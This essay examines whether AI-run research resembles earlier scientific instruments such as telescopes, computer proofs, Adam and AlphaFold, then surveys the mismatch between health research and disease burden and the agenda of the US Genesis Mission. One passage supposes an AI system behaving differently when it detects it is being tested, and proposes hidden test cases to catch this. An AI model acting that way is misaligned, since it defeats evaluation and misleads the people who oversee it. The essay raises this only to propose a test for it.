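In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He imagined a Martian mathematician, Simon, so brilliant that people come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Appealing to a computer, he argued, has the same form, but we have empirical evidence that computers are reliable. Mathematicians who accept the theorem therefore let something like an experiment into mathematics.

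Tymoczko seems right about the evidence, but his point may matter less than he thought, since mathematicians also accept human proofs that are too long for any one person to check. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a significant error in a part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In the 1990s another team published a simpler proof that still used a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a *formal proof*, written in code that a program checks step by step.

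People still supplied the proof's strategy, and a program checked the cases. According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians accepted the proof partly because they could understand both the strategy and the program, whereas an AI-generated proof may come without a strategy that anyone understands.

### A robot that chose its own experiments

The robot scientist Adam did more than any of these devices. Ross King and colleagues described it in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam studied enzymes that biologists believed were at work in baker's yeast but hadn't matched to any gene. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes from other organisms to propose which gene made which enzyme. It then picked yeast strains that lacked a proposed gene, grew them with different nutrients, measured their growth and tested the differences statistically.

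Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of them. King's team confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments. They also found strong earlier evidence in the literature for six of the hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open because its database was incomplete. A-Lab later made a similar mistake with compounds that chemists had already reported.

Adam was therefore a working closed loop 17 years ago. Its makers chose the organism, the type of question and the model it reasoned from. Adam recorded its work in a logical language that linked 6.6 million growth measurements to the hypotheses they tested, so a biologist could trace any conclusion back to the data. Jedlička notes that people had explicitly written all the rules in older discovery programs, such as BACON, which searched for simple numerical laws. This was largely true of Adam too, but it isn't true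 of the language models that run recent projects.

### AlphaFold

The closest recent precedent is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, called amino acids. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had measured, and nobody can fully explain how it turns a sequence into a shape.

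Even so, biologists had good ways to test AlphaFold. In a 2020 contest, teams were given the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom, and the next best team's was nearly three times as large. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its developers treat scores above 90 as very reliable and warn users not to interpret regions below 50. When they released predictions for human proteins in 2021, only about 58% of the amino acids scored above 70.

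The score comes from the same opaque network as the prediction, so it deserves trust only as far as people have checked it against measurements. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues made such a check and reported in 2024 that even very confident predictions sometimes differ from the measured shape, so they recommended treating predictions as hypotheses. People also chose what to use the predictions for. Matthew Higgins's group at Oxford had struggled for years to determine the shape of a malaria protein that might make a good vaccine target, and a prediction helped them interpret their blurred measurements.

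### Instrument or expert?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who doesn't know everything relevant to whether its results are justified. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. Telescopes were partly opaque to Galileo but aren't to a modern lens maker. A process is *essentially opaque* if human limits prevent anyone from ever knowing all the relevant steps. Koskinen discusses the claim that many AI applications are opaque in this way.

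Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what could justify scientists in believing the outputs of an opaque neural network. He first considers a good track record, but finds that it isn't enough justification outside the tested conditions. Two networks with equal test scores can behave very differently in use. Extreme cases are also common in many fields, and a test set can easily miss them.

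Scientists might instead trust the network as an instrument. Duede divides instruments into two types. A Geiger counter works through a physical process, in which radiation knocks electrons loose in a gas and sets off a cascade that the device detects. This happens whether or not the user understands it. A simulation works through theory, by solving equations, and scientists have reasons to accept both the equations and the methods used to solve them. A neural network has no such physical link to what it describes, and nobody can say what principles its millions of numbers encode.

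Scientists might instead trust a neural network as they trust an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. But these are reasons to think that a good proof exists, and somebody can read that proof. Even if a neural network has reasons, nobody can inspect them. Duede concludes that scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, but on a new kind of ground that philosophers haven't yet worked out. One promising candidate is experiments on the networks themselves.

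Duede's argument applies only when scientists accept a network's output without checking it, and he agrees that opacity is irrelevant when they can verify the output independently. When GPT-5 proposed mixtures for making protein at Ginkgo, robots measured the result, so nobody had to trust GPT-5 as an instrument or as an expert. At A-Lab, software interpreted the X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab team had to trust that interpretation. Many AI projects include both kinds of step, so it makes little sense to ask whether the whole system is an instrument.

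Language models blur the line further because they give reasons in words. A chemist can check those reasons like anybody else's. But the words may not describe the computation that produced the answer, so they are weak evidence that an unchecked answer is right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that people don't usually treat calculators or measuring instruments as authorities the way they treat doctors. The danger is that scientists will give a fluent system an expert's authority after testing it less than they would an instrument.

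### Four features of a safe instrument

The earlier handovers went well in large part because scientists knew the conditions under which the device worked and could calibrate it by some independent method, and because people chose what to study with it and worked out what the results meant. But in most of these cases, at least one of the four features was only partly present.

| Case | Known scope | Independent calibration | Human choice of target | Human reading |
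|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope in 1610 | On Earth only | Ships and buildings, then other telescopes | Yes | Yes |
| Microscope | Learned by practice | Unrelated kinds of microscope | Yes | Yes |
| Collider trigger | For known particles | Z bosons and random samples | Yes, through the rules | Only of the data it keeps |
| Four-colour proof | Yes | Later proofs and programs | Yes | Of the strategy, not every case |
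| Adam | One part of yeast biology | Manual experiments | Of the field, not each experiment | Yes |
| AlphaFold | Partly, through its score | Measured shapes | Yes | Of the shape, not how it arose |

When one feature of an earlier instrument was weak, others made up for it. Nobody could read all the cases in the four-colour proof, but mathematicians knew exactly what the program was supposed to do. AI-run research has to meet the same standard, though its features are often weaker.

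**Known scope.** A language model will answer almost any question, often sounding equally confident whether it is right or wrong. A-Lab's narrower software also gave no warning that disordered metals were outside its scope. Developers also replace their models often. Molecule.one moved from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 4 Argon within months, and what chemists had learned about the first model's weaknesses may not apply to the second.

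Duran defends relying on opaque algorithms that have good records. Critics object that such algorithms can make errors that are too rare to affect the statistics but serious when they happen. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. It would take about 30,000 tests without a mistake to be 95% sure that the true rate was below one in 10,000. Running that many tests is easy if each one is a calculation, but impossible if each one is a clinical trial.

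Independent calibration is the strongest feature of AI-run research wherever a laboratory can measure the outcome. It gets weaker when one AI model checks another, because models can share blind spots, just as two microscopes can share a flaw if their lenses came from the same faulty mould. Scientists can calibrate a microscope with a known grid, but they have no comparable standard for a choice of question, because there is no research agenda that everyone knows to be right.

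People still set the broad aims of most AI projects, but the ranking of ideas within those aims works rather like the trigger in a particle detector, which selects the collisions to record. In the Chan–Lam project, chemists picked only from proposals that the AI had ranked near the top. Physicists can read their trigger's rules and sample what it rejects. Chemists could do similar sampling by occasionally testing a few low-ranked proposals chosen at random. If those did about as well as the top-ranked ones, the ranking would be adding little.

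A thermometer gives a number that somebody has to interpret, but an AI system can also supply a written interpretation. Ting and colleagues therefore say that astronomers are "not simply adopting better instruments" and that the output of AI systems must be interpreted, not just read. Readers can still interpret the output themselves, but the system doesn't require them to.

An agent that picks the question, runs the test, analyses the data and writes the paper could be weak on all four features. None of the precedents was weak on all four, so their success is poor evidence that such an agent would be safe.

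### Degree or kind

People who think AI differs from earlier instruments only in degree can reply that opinions about what machines mustn't do have often been wrong. Bichat distrusted microscopes, but his successors came to rely on them, and mathematicians came to accept computer proofs. *Experience generalized* argues that the authority of experience always came from an unbroken physical connection between the thing observed and the record of it, never from human senses, and that instruments can now provide this connection on their own. If so, a robot's measurement is as good as a person's. People who hold this view can add that in 2009 the robot Adam ran the full cycle of hypothesis and experiment without weakening anyone's control over biology.

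The reply is convincing for measurement and for tools such as AlphaFold, which scientists can check and use for their own purposes. Adam is weaker support, because it worked on one narrow type of question and reasoned from a model that people had supplied. Heidari and Mohseni's point that AI can take over the whole cycle, including the checking, is stronger when the system can also change the question.

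Two observations would show that AI differs in kind from other scientific instruments. The first is an AI system behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. A thermometer can't detect a test, so its calibration readings are a fair guide to its readings in use. Researchers could check an AI system for this by hiding test cases among real work and comparing the error rates with those from open tests. The second is a field in which people using other methods can no longer find errors planted in an AI's results, because then only AI systems could calibrate AI systems.

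The most direct test of whether AI is one more scientific instrument would be to switch it off for a month. When a laboratory loses its electron microscope, its staff know what they can no longer see, and they can still say which question they were working on and why. If scientists who lost their AI system couldn't explain the purpose of their last experiment or decide what to study next, the AI had been doing work that no telescope or microscope does.

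## Did science run by people serve people's needs?

People still chose what to study when they used telescopes, particle detectors and computer proofs, but they may not have chosen what other people most needed. Medical research is a good place to check this, because researchers have estimated both how much harm each disease does and how much study it gets. Medicine also has demanding experimental tests, but a trial can only test a drug that somebody has paid to develop.

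### The 10/90 gap

In 1990 an international commission compared how health research money was spent with where people were dying. Less than 5% of the money went to diseases specific to developing countries, where 93% of the world's preventable deaths occurred, according to *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* (von Philipsborn, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2015). Later in the decade the Global Forum for Health Research, which promoted research on the health problems of poorer countries, began to speak of a "10/90 gap".

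People who repeated the phrase gave it different meanings. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) quotes a version in which 10% of the money goes to diseases that account for 90% of the world's health problems. In *Strategies for Aspiring Biomedical Researchers in Resource-Limited Environments* (Garcia and Curioso, 2008), the 10% goes to problems affecting 90% of the world's population. In *The developing world in The New England Journal of Medicine*, it goes to poor countries, which bear 90% of the burden. A London laboratory's spending on malaria would count as research on a poor country's disease but not as money that went to a poor country.

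The 1990 comparison also made the neglect look worse than it was because it mixed two categories. A man in India who died young of a heart attack would add to the 93%, but research on heart attacks would not add to the 5%, even though that research might have saved him.

Von Philipsborn and colleagues found that 26 poverty-related diseases accounted for 14% of the global disease burden but received 1.3% of global spending on health research. Per unit of burden, those diseases received about a twelfth as much as all other diseases. The "10/90" slogan, which holds that 10% of the spending goes to 90% of the burden, implies one eighty-first, so it overstated the gap, though the gap was still very large.

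### New drugs for neglected diseases

Counting new medicines gives a more concrete measure. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues published the best-known count in 2002. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson repeated it with the same method in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases* (2010) and found twice as many drugs for tropical diseases and tuberculosis. They also found that regulators had not approved five of Trouiller's 16 drugs within the period studied. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* gives the main results of a later count by Belen Pedrique and colleagues, published in 2013.

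| Count | Years | New products | For neglected diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouiller and colleagues | 1975–1999 | 1,393 | 16 (1.1%) |
| Cohen and colleagues, same method | 1975–1999 | 1,393 | 32 (2.3%) |
| Pedrique and colleagues | 2000–2011 | 850 | 37 (4.4%) |
| Pedrique and colleagues, new chemical entities only | 2000–2011 | 336 | 4 (1.2%) |

The count depends heavily on how a new product is defined. Pedrique's 37 products include eight vaccines and 25 new uses or formulations of existing drugs. Only four contained a substance new to medicine, which is the fairest figure to compare with the earlier counts and shows no improvement. But a new use for an old drug can help patients just as much, and eflornithine began as a cancer drug. By either count, the share is well below the 10.5% of disease burden that neglected diseases caused in Pedrique's period. For the narrower group of neglected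 tropical diseases, which leaves out malaria and tuberculosis, *Innovation in neglected tropical disease drug discovery and development* reports five products out of 850, none of them a new substance.

### Which diseases researchers study

Drug counts mostly reflect what companies do, while published papers also cover research at universities. To compare published research with need, researchers measure the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

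*Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) matched papers on 111 conditions with the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) that each condition caused in 2002 and 2004. The researchers estimated the market for treating each condition by multiplying the DALYs in each country by average income there. A condition that causes a million DALYs in a country has an estimated market there of $50 billion if the average income is $50,000, and $2 billion if it is $2,000.

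Worldwide, the size of a condition's market predicted how many papers researchers published on it, but its burden did not. Each extra $10 billion in market size was associated with about 3.6% more papers the following year and 5.2% more randomised trials, the studies closest to a product. The association shrank when Evans and colleagues controlled for broad categories of disease, so it arises largely because some groups, such as cancers, have bigger markets than others, such as parasitic infections.

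Within countries, by contrast, researchers published about 74% more papers on a condition for every 10 million DALYs it caused there. They responded mainly to the illness around them, and most of them worked in rich countries. The burden data covered only two years, close together, so the study can't prove that illness caused the research.

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found much the same for papers published from 2010 to 2014. High-income countries had 10% of the disease burden but produced close to 80% of the papers. Diseases that weigh most heavily on those countries, such as breast cancer, got ten times as many papers per DALY as diseases found almost only in poorer ones, such as malaria. Poor countries can't make up the difference themselves. They devoted 36% of their papers to diseases like malaria but supplied only 6% of the world's papers on them, while rich countries supplied 58%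 by devoting 3% of theirs.

Research shouldn't match the burden of disease exactly. Many women die in childbirth because good care that already exists doesn't reach them, and more laboratory work wouldn't help them much. Some diseases are easier to make progress on than others. But it is risky to assume that medicine already knows enough about illnesses in poor countries. Doctors long recommended giving fluids quickly to African children with severe infections, as hospitals in rich countries do. When researchers finally tested this in Africa, in a trial of about 3,100 children published in 2011, roughly 10.5% of those who got rapid fluids died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who didn't.

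Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, linked 8.6 million papers to disease burden from 1999 to 2021 and at first sight found good news. The mismatch between research and burden halved between 1999 and 2019. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up

r × ln(r / b)

over all diseases, where r is a disease's share of research and b is its share of burden. The result is zero when the shares match. Suppose infections cause half of all burden and get 20% of research, and chronic diseases get the other 80%. The divergence is 0.19. If better sanitation then cuts infections to 40% of the burden, the divergence falls to 0.09, although no scientist has changed what they study.

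When Schmallenbach and colleagues froze research shares at their 1999 values and let only the disease burden change, they got almost exactly the improvement that had occurred. When they froze the burden and let research change, there was no improvement. They also checked whether research responded to changes in burden with a delay of up to ten years and found no such response.

### Who pays for the question

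Funders also influence which questions scientists ask about diseases that get plenty of attention. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence across several fields in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*. According to their university (University of Sydney, 2018), 19 of the 36 articles they found showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that it can sell.

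Industry-funded research can be accurate and still leave important questions unanswered. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, about 40% of which dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food. Exercise affects health, so all the exercise projects could have been sound. But officials who relied on this research would have read far more about exercise than about processed food. Drug companies can similarly choose which comparisons to test. A 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs or with a different dose of the same one. Even a flawless trial of this kind could leave doctors not knowing whether a competitor's cheaper drug works better.

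The evidence is mixed. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded and other long-term diet studies. But few of the studies disclosed food-industry funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Another check is to compare trials with patients' own priorities. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, forms partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the most important unanswered questions about treating a condition. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the treatments in the first 14 partnerships' priorities with those in a sample of trials that recruited in Britain. Drugs, including vaccines, made up 18% of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, 37% of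 those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Education, psychological therapy, exercise, social care and similar treatments made up 59%, 32% and 3% respectively, according to a later correction to the paper.

The comparison is rough, since priorities agreed in 2012 could hardly have affected trials that began in 2005, and trial registers may miss some studies of non-drug treatments. The figures for non-commercial trials are the most informative, because no company was paying for those trials and drugs' share of them was still twice their share of the priorities set by patients and clinicians. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent*, a review of research on kidney disease, found a similar gap, with only about 20% of clinical research addressing the ten questions that patients on or near dialysis ranked highest.

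### Undone science

Missing research is hard to notice because a study that nobody carried out leaves no data to criticise. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society groups think could bring broad benefits but that remains unfunded, unfinished or ignored. They argue that these gaps follow a pattern because research is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so knowledge tends to rest on the interests and assumptions of privileged groups.

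One of their cases is the dispute over chlorine around the Great Lakes of North America. By the early 1990s, some campaigners wanted industry to give up most uses of chlorine, because chlorinated chemicals such as the pesticide DDT had turned out to be toxic. Regulators in the United States and Canada restricted chemicals one at a time, on proof of harm, but there were thousands of chlorinated substances and they could never test them all. Meanwhile, companies had spent decades improving chlorine chemistry, and few people had looked for alternatives. Each test regulators ran might have been accurate, but nobody had done the research that would have shown whether industry could manage without chlorine.

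The definition of undone science depends on what campaigners think is worth studying, and they can be wrong. People who believed that a vaccine caused autism kept demanding more research after large studies had found no link. A claim of undone science is a good reason to look for missing research, but each request still needs to be judged on its merits.

### Why the pattern lasts

This neglect need not have been intentional. Viergever (2013), in *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed*, attributes it to the private sector's dependence on market incentives and a lack of coordination among public and charitable funders.

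A patent lets its owner keep competitors out for about 20 years, so its value depends on how much buyers can pay in that time. This favours hair-loss drugs over drugs for sleeping sickness, which mostly affects poor people. No company can profitably patent a breathing exercise, which helps explain why commercial trials so rarely test such treatments.

Careers are a weaker influence, and the evidence on them is mixed. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that papers on poor countries' diseases appeared in top-ranked journals slightly more often than papers on rich countries' diseases, the opposite of what they expected. But in middle-income countries such as China and India, papers by purely domestic teams drew fewer citations the more their subject was a disease of poor countries. Researchers there may therefore gain more recognition by studying rich countries' diseases. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues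 call this explanation speculative, partly because formal reward schemes are usually based on journals rather than citations.

Existing research also attracts more research. Scientists take years to train in a subject, and funders want to see a track record in it before they fund more work. Evans and colleagues found that every 10,000 earlier papers on a condition were associated with about 3% more new ones, after accounting for disease burden and market size.

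Covid showed that research priorities can change. Papers on respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes Covid, rose from 3% of research on diseases in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years. Scientists from many fields switched topics within months. Schmallenbach and colleagues credit quick and focused funding. It probably also mattered that funders could catch the disease themselves.

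### A drug that a company had dropped

Médecins Sans Frontières, which had campaigned for eflornithine, founded the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative in 2003 with public research bodies from Brazil, France, India, Kenya and Malaysia. The initiative is a non-profit that raises money from governments and charities and pays others to do much of the research. In 2005 it began searching a family of old compounds for a possible treatment for sleeping sickness. It found fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had dropped in the 1980s before testing it in people.

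By the time fexinidazole reached its main trial, patients with late-stage disease could already get a good treatment, a combination of eflornithine and nifurtimox, but it required 14 infusions in hospital over a week. Fexinidazole is a ten-day course of tablets. In a trial of 394 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, after 18 months treatment had succeeded in 91% of those who took the tablets and 98% of those who had the infusions. A system designed only to raise the cure rate would have rejected fexinidazole. The initiative wanted it because many patients live far from any hospital that can give infusions. The European regulator endorsed the drug in November 2018, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo approved it a month later.

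Screening teams and donated drugs were mainly responsible for bringing the sleeping sickness epidemic under control, before fexinidazole tablets were in use. Countries reported nearly 40,000 cases to the World Health Organization in 1998 and fewer than 1,000 in 2018. Delivering existing treatments therefore achieved more than the new drug could have.

The initiative was one of several partnerships that used public and charitable money to develop drugs with companies. Cohen and colleagues found that such partnerships paid for the clinical development of seven neglected-disease products between 1975 and 1999 and 12 between 2000 and May 2009, a rise from about 0.3 a year to 1.3. Companies working alone went from about 1.5 products a year to 1.3. The numbers are small, but nearly all of the growth came from the partnerships.

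Funding for neglected diseases rose steeply after 1999, but the growth has since stopped. Trouiller's team put spending on drugs for malaria, tuberculosis, leishmaniasis and sleeping sickness at under $70 million in 1999. By 2007, according to Cohen and colleagues, funders were spending $980 million on roughly the same group of diseases. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), the report of the annual G-FINDER survey, put all research funding for neglected diseases at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) compares the $806 million spent on tuberculosis in 2023 with the $5 billion a year that governments had promised to aim for. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* reports that the World Health Organization's list of neglected tropical diseases covers 20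 diseases or groups of diseases, for which 1.65 billion people still needed treatment in 2021.

The correction also depends on a few funders. The Gates Foundation supplied 83% of philanthropic funding for neglected-disease research in 2023, according to *Smart Decisions*. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that US public money supported 41% of sub-Saharan Africa's papers on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. In their simulation, withdrawing that kind of support abroad over five years made the mismatch between research and disease burden 25% worse than it would otherwise have been.

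### Promising to buy

Donors can also change what companies earn. Under an advance purchase commitment, they promise to buy a product at a set price if it meets an agreed standard. A company with compounds A and B expects revenue of 6 from A. B has a 0.3 chance of working, so a promise would have to raise its revenue if it works from 1 to more than 20 before the company preferred it. That is expensive, but donors pay only if the product works.

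In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies got about $7 a dose at first, and in return agreed to go on supplying poor countries at no more than $3.50. The economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had since received the vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the price was still too high. The scheme got vaccines to children whose parents couldn't have paid for them, but it is weak evidence that a promise can produce new science, because companies had already developed vaccines of this type, or nearly had, for rich countries.

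### Asking patients

The James Lind Alliance tries to influence the research agenda before anyone has designed a study. Each of its partnerships asks patients, carers and clinicians open questions in a survey, such as what they would like research to answer. Staff combine similar replies and remove questions that good, recent reviews have already settled. A public vote reduces the list to about 30, and a workshop chooses ten. Workshop participants discuss and rank the questions in small groups, which the organisers reshuffle. Neutral facilitators try to stop the professionals from dominating.

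Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British network of respiratory researchers, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have noticed how much support there was for studying breathing exercises. Crowe and colleagues report that a randomised trial was funded as a result. In a 2018 British trial of 655 adults with asthma, breathing retraining improved quality of life but not lung function. Patients had asked about a treatment that helped them and that a drug company would have had little reason to test.

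One trial is a modest result, and Crowe and colleagues say that some partnerships have been better than others at getting funders to act. Patients with rare diseases have achieved more by organising themselves. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* credits patient associations with winning medical and political attention for diseases that mainstream research had long neglected, and finds organised groups considerably more effective than panels of unorganised citizens.

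### How the five views fare

This history most weakens the view that science serves people because it depends on scientists. Companies couldn't develop drugs without chemists, yet no newly developed drug for sleeping sickness was approved between eflornithine in 1990 and fexinidazole in 2018. The best evidence for that view is that researchers study the illnesses of their own countries, as we would expect if they shared their neighbours' needs. But governments mostly fund research at home (Devex, *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*), so the same pattern would appear if only the funders, and not the scientists, had preferences.

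Scientists did help by drawing attention to the problem. Cohen and colleagues say that Trouiller's count spurred leading figures to call for more investment. The count missed half of the drugs, but correcting it made little difference to the case for spending more.

The view that people must choose the questions holds up best, but people were also choosing them during the years of neglect. The neglect eased when people with the illness helped choose, or when somebody agreed to pay on their behalf. That is closer to Kitcher's ideal of a conversation in which everyone's needs count than to the usual arrangement between scientists and funders.

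The evidence favours criticism from a wide range of people, as Longino proposed, over criticism through Polanyi's chains of neighbouring experts. Leading journals accepted papers on poor countries' diseases as readily as other papers, so reviewers were probably not the obstacle. The problem was the papers that nobody wrote. Reviewers never see those, but doctors in African clinics and patients with asthma could see what was missing. Experiments worked well when somebody paid for them. The fluid trial overturned a dangerous practice, and the fexinidazole trial measured the tablets' effects. The campaign for eflornithine had shown that a better understanding of sleeping sickness would have made little difference.

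People made all these corrections, but that is weak evidence that only people could have made them, because there were no AI systems to try. An AI system could probably have counted Trouiller's drugs more accurately, and it might have found fexinidazole in the old literature within a day. But it could not have committed $1.5 billion of other people's money or asked about asthma from the experience of having it. This evidence suggests that a funder would put responsiveness to patients' needs at less risk by replacing its chemists with AI than by keeping them and no longer listening to patients.

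## Who chooses the questions for AI-run research now?

Companies and public funders neglected sleeping sickness for decades before AI chemists existed. The same kinds of organisation now set the goals of AI-run research, along with the companies that own the models. Their choices depend partly on what data exist to train a model and what a robot can measure. Ginkgo's robots, for instance, could measure their protein because it glows.

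### A national list of questions

The US government has published an unusually detailed list of goals for AI in science. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and describes the United States as in a race for technological dominance.

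It gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to propose at least 20 "challenges" in fields including manufacturing, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies. The secretary must update it every year to reflect progress, new national needs and the administration's research priorities. As written, none of these steps involves anyone outside the government. University scientists take part only later, when they apply for money to work on the challenges. They therefore have less say than under what Kitcher called external elitism, in which scientists and funders decide together.

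The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets out the first list of 26 challenges. Nine have the word "nuclear" in their titles, and none names a disease. This isn't surprising, since the department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and justified its choices largely by the data and equipment it already had. For example, it cited more than 30 years of records from its own processing plants to justify including nuclear cleanup.

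In July 2026 more than 15 agencies joined, and the list grew to 33 challenges. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* groups them under five themes.

| Theme | Challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | Causes of chronic disease |
| Industry | 5 | Supply of critical minerals |
| Infrastructure and energy | 7 | Fusion power |
| Discovery | 8 | Autonomous laboratories |
| Security | 9 | Design of weapon components |

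The additions show how much the list depends on who draws it up. Childhood cancer and veterans' health appeared once the health and veterans' departments were involved. These are real needs, but they are all American ones, and no agency involved represents people with sleeping sickness.

### What Genesis had done by November 2026

In July the department chose 278 projects from what it called its largest ever response to a call for proposals. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department announced 12 larger awards totaling $159 million for work on subjects including fusion, geothermal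 energy, enzymes, microchips and particle physics. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects.

The mission has few scientific results so far, as one would expect after a few months. The Department of Energy credits an AI-guided system at one national laboratory with recovering rare earth elements from old magnets, and magnesium from the salty water that comes up with oil and gas. It also features a tool for simulating materials, but that tool won an award in 2023, two years before the mission existed. Most of the newly funded projects have targets but no results yet.

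Elected politicians can check this agenda through the budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. But refusing money is a blunt way to influence a research agenda, because it doesn't add missing questions.

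People disagree about whether Genesis adds to other research or displaces it. Critics find the administration's research goals hard to reconcile with its cuts to federal science agencies, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) describes how Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If money is moving from projects that scientists proposed to projects on the government's list, the agenda is changing more than the new awards suggest. Comparing the department's grants in the same subjects before and after 2025 would show whether money is moving this way.

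### Paying in computing time

The government doesn't own enough computing power to run Genesis alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the hoped-for speed depends on access to large technology companies' AI supercomputers, and lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as partners. By November industry had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop. AIP reports that Google contributed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models.

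The form of these gifts affects which questions researchers can study. A university could use $1 million in cash to pay nurses to follow patients in a rural clinic for several years, but $1 million in cloud credits would only pay for computing, such as searching genomes or running simulations. Credits therefore favour research that a computer can do, whether or not Google intends this. The companies also decide which models to offer and when to withdraw them, so a laboratory that builds its methods around one model depends on the plans of the company that owns it.

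Public computing could offset this. The United States has a shared pool for researchers, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. But UIDP's *Industry-Integrated PhD (I-PhD) Scholars Program* notes that the resource increasingly appears to serve only Genesis. If so, an ecologist whose question falls outside the 33 challenges has one fewer place to apply for computing.

The European Union spreads the choice more widely. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a shared institute for AI in science, with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The European Parliament and member governments set Horizon Europe's aims by law, and national representatives vote on the plans that turn those aims into calls for proposals. The European Research Council, also part of Horizon Europe, lets scientists in any field propose their own questions,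 and panels of scientists choose among them on merit.

More people have a formal say under these rules than under Genesis. It isn't clear that the rules produce research closer to people's needs, since panels of scientists tend to favour what interests scientists, as Polanyi thought they should. Neither system consults patients about research questions the way the James Lind Alliance does.

### Scientists who follow the data

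AI can also change which questions scientists study without anyone drawing up a list of them. The best-known evidence comes from Hao and colleagues. According to Physics World, they analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. A language model identified the papers that used AI, and people checked a sample of its decisions. AAP's *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies* reports that 310,957 papers used AI, about 0.75% of the total.

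Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders about 1.4 years earlier. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that, across science as a whole, AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Papers that cited the same earlier work interacted less with one another, a pattern the study calls "lonely crowds". The study's explanation is that scientists who use AI move to areas with plenty of data, where the tools work best.

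Hao and colleagues got the 4.63% figure by placing papers on a numerical map according to their content and measuring how widely they spread, so it doesn't mean that one topic in 22 died out. Most of the period they studied came before language models could do research, so the study is mainly about scientists using machine learning as a tool and provides little direct evidence about AI-run research.

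It also shows an association, which may not be an effect of AI. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists, AI has no effect on how much anyone publishes. A hundred of them work in large, well-equipped laboratories and publish ten papers each, while the other 900 publish two each. If 60 scientists in the large laboratories and 40 of the others use AI, the users will average 6.8 papers and the non-users about 2.4, a nearly threefold difference that AI did not cause.

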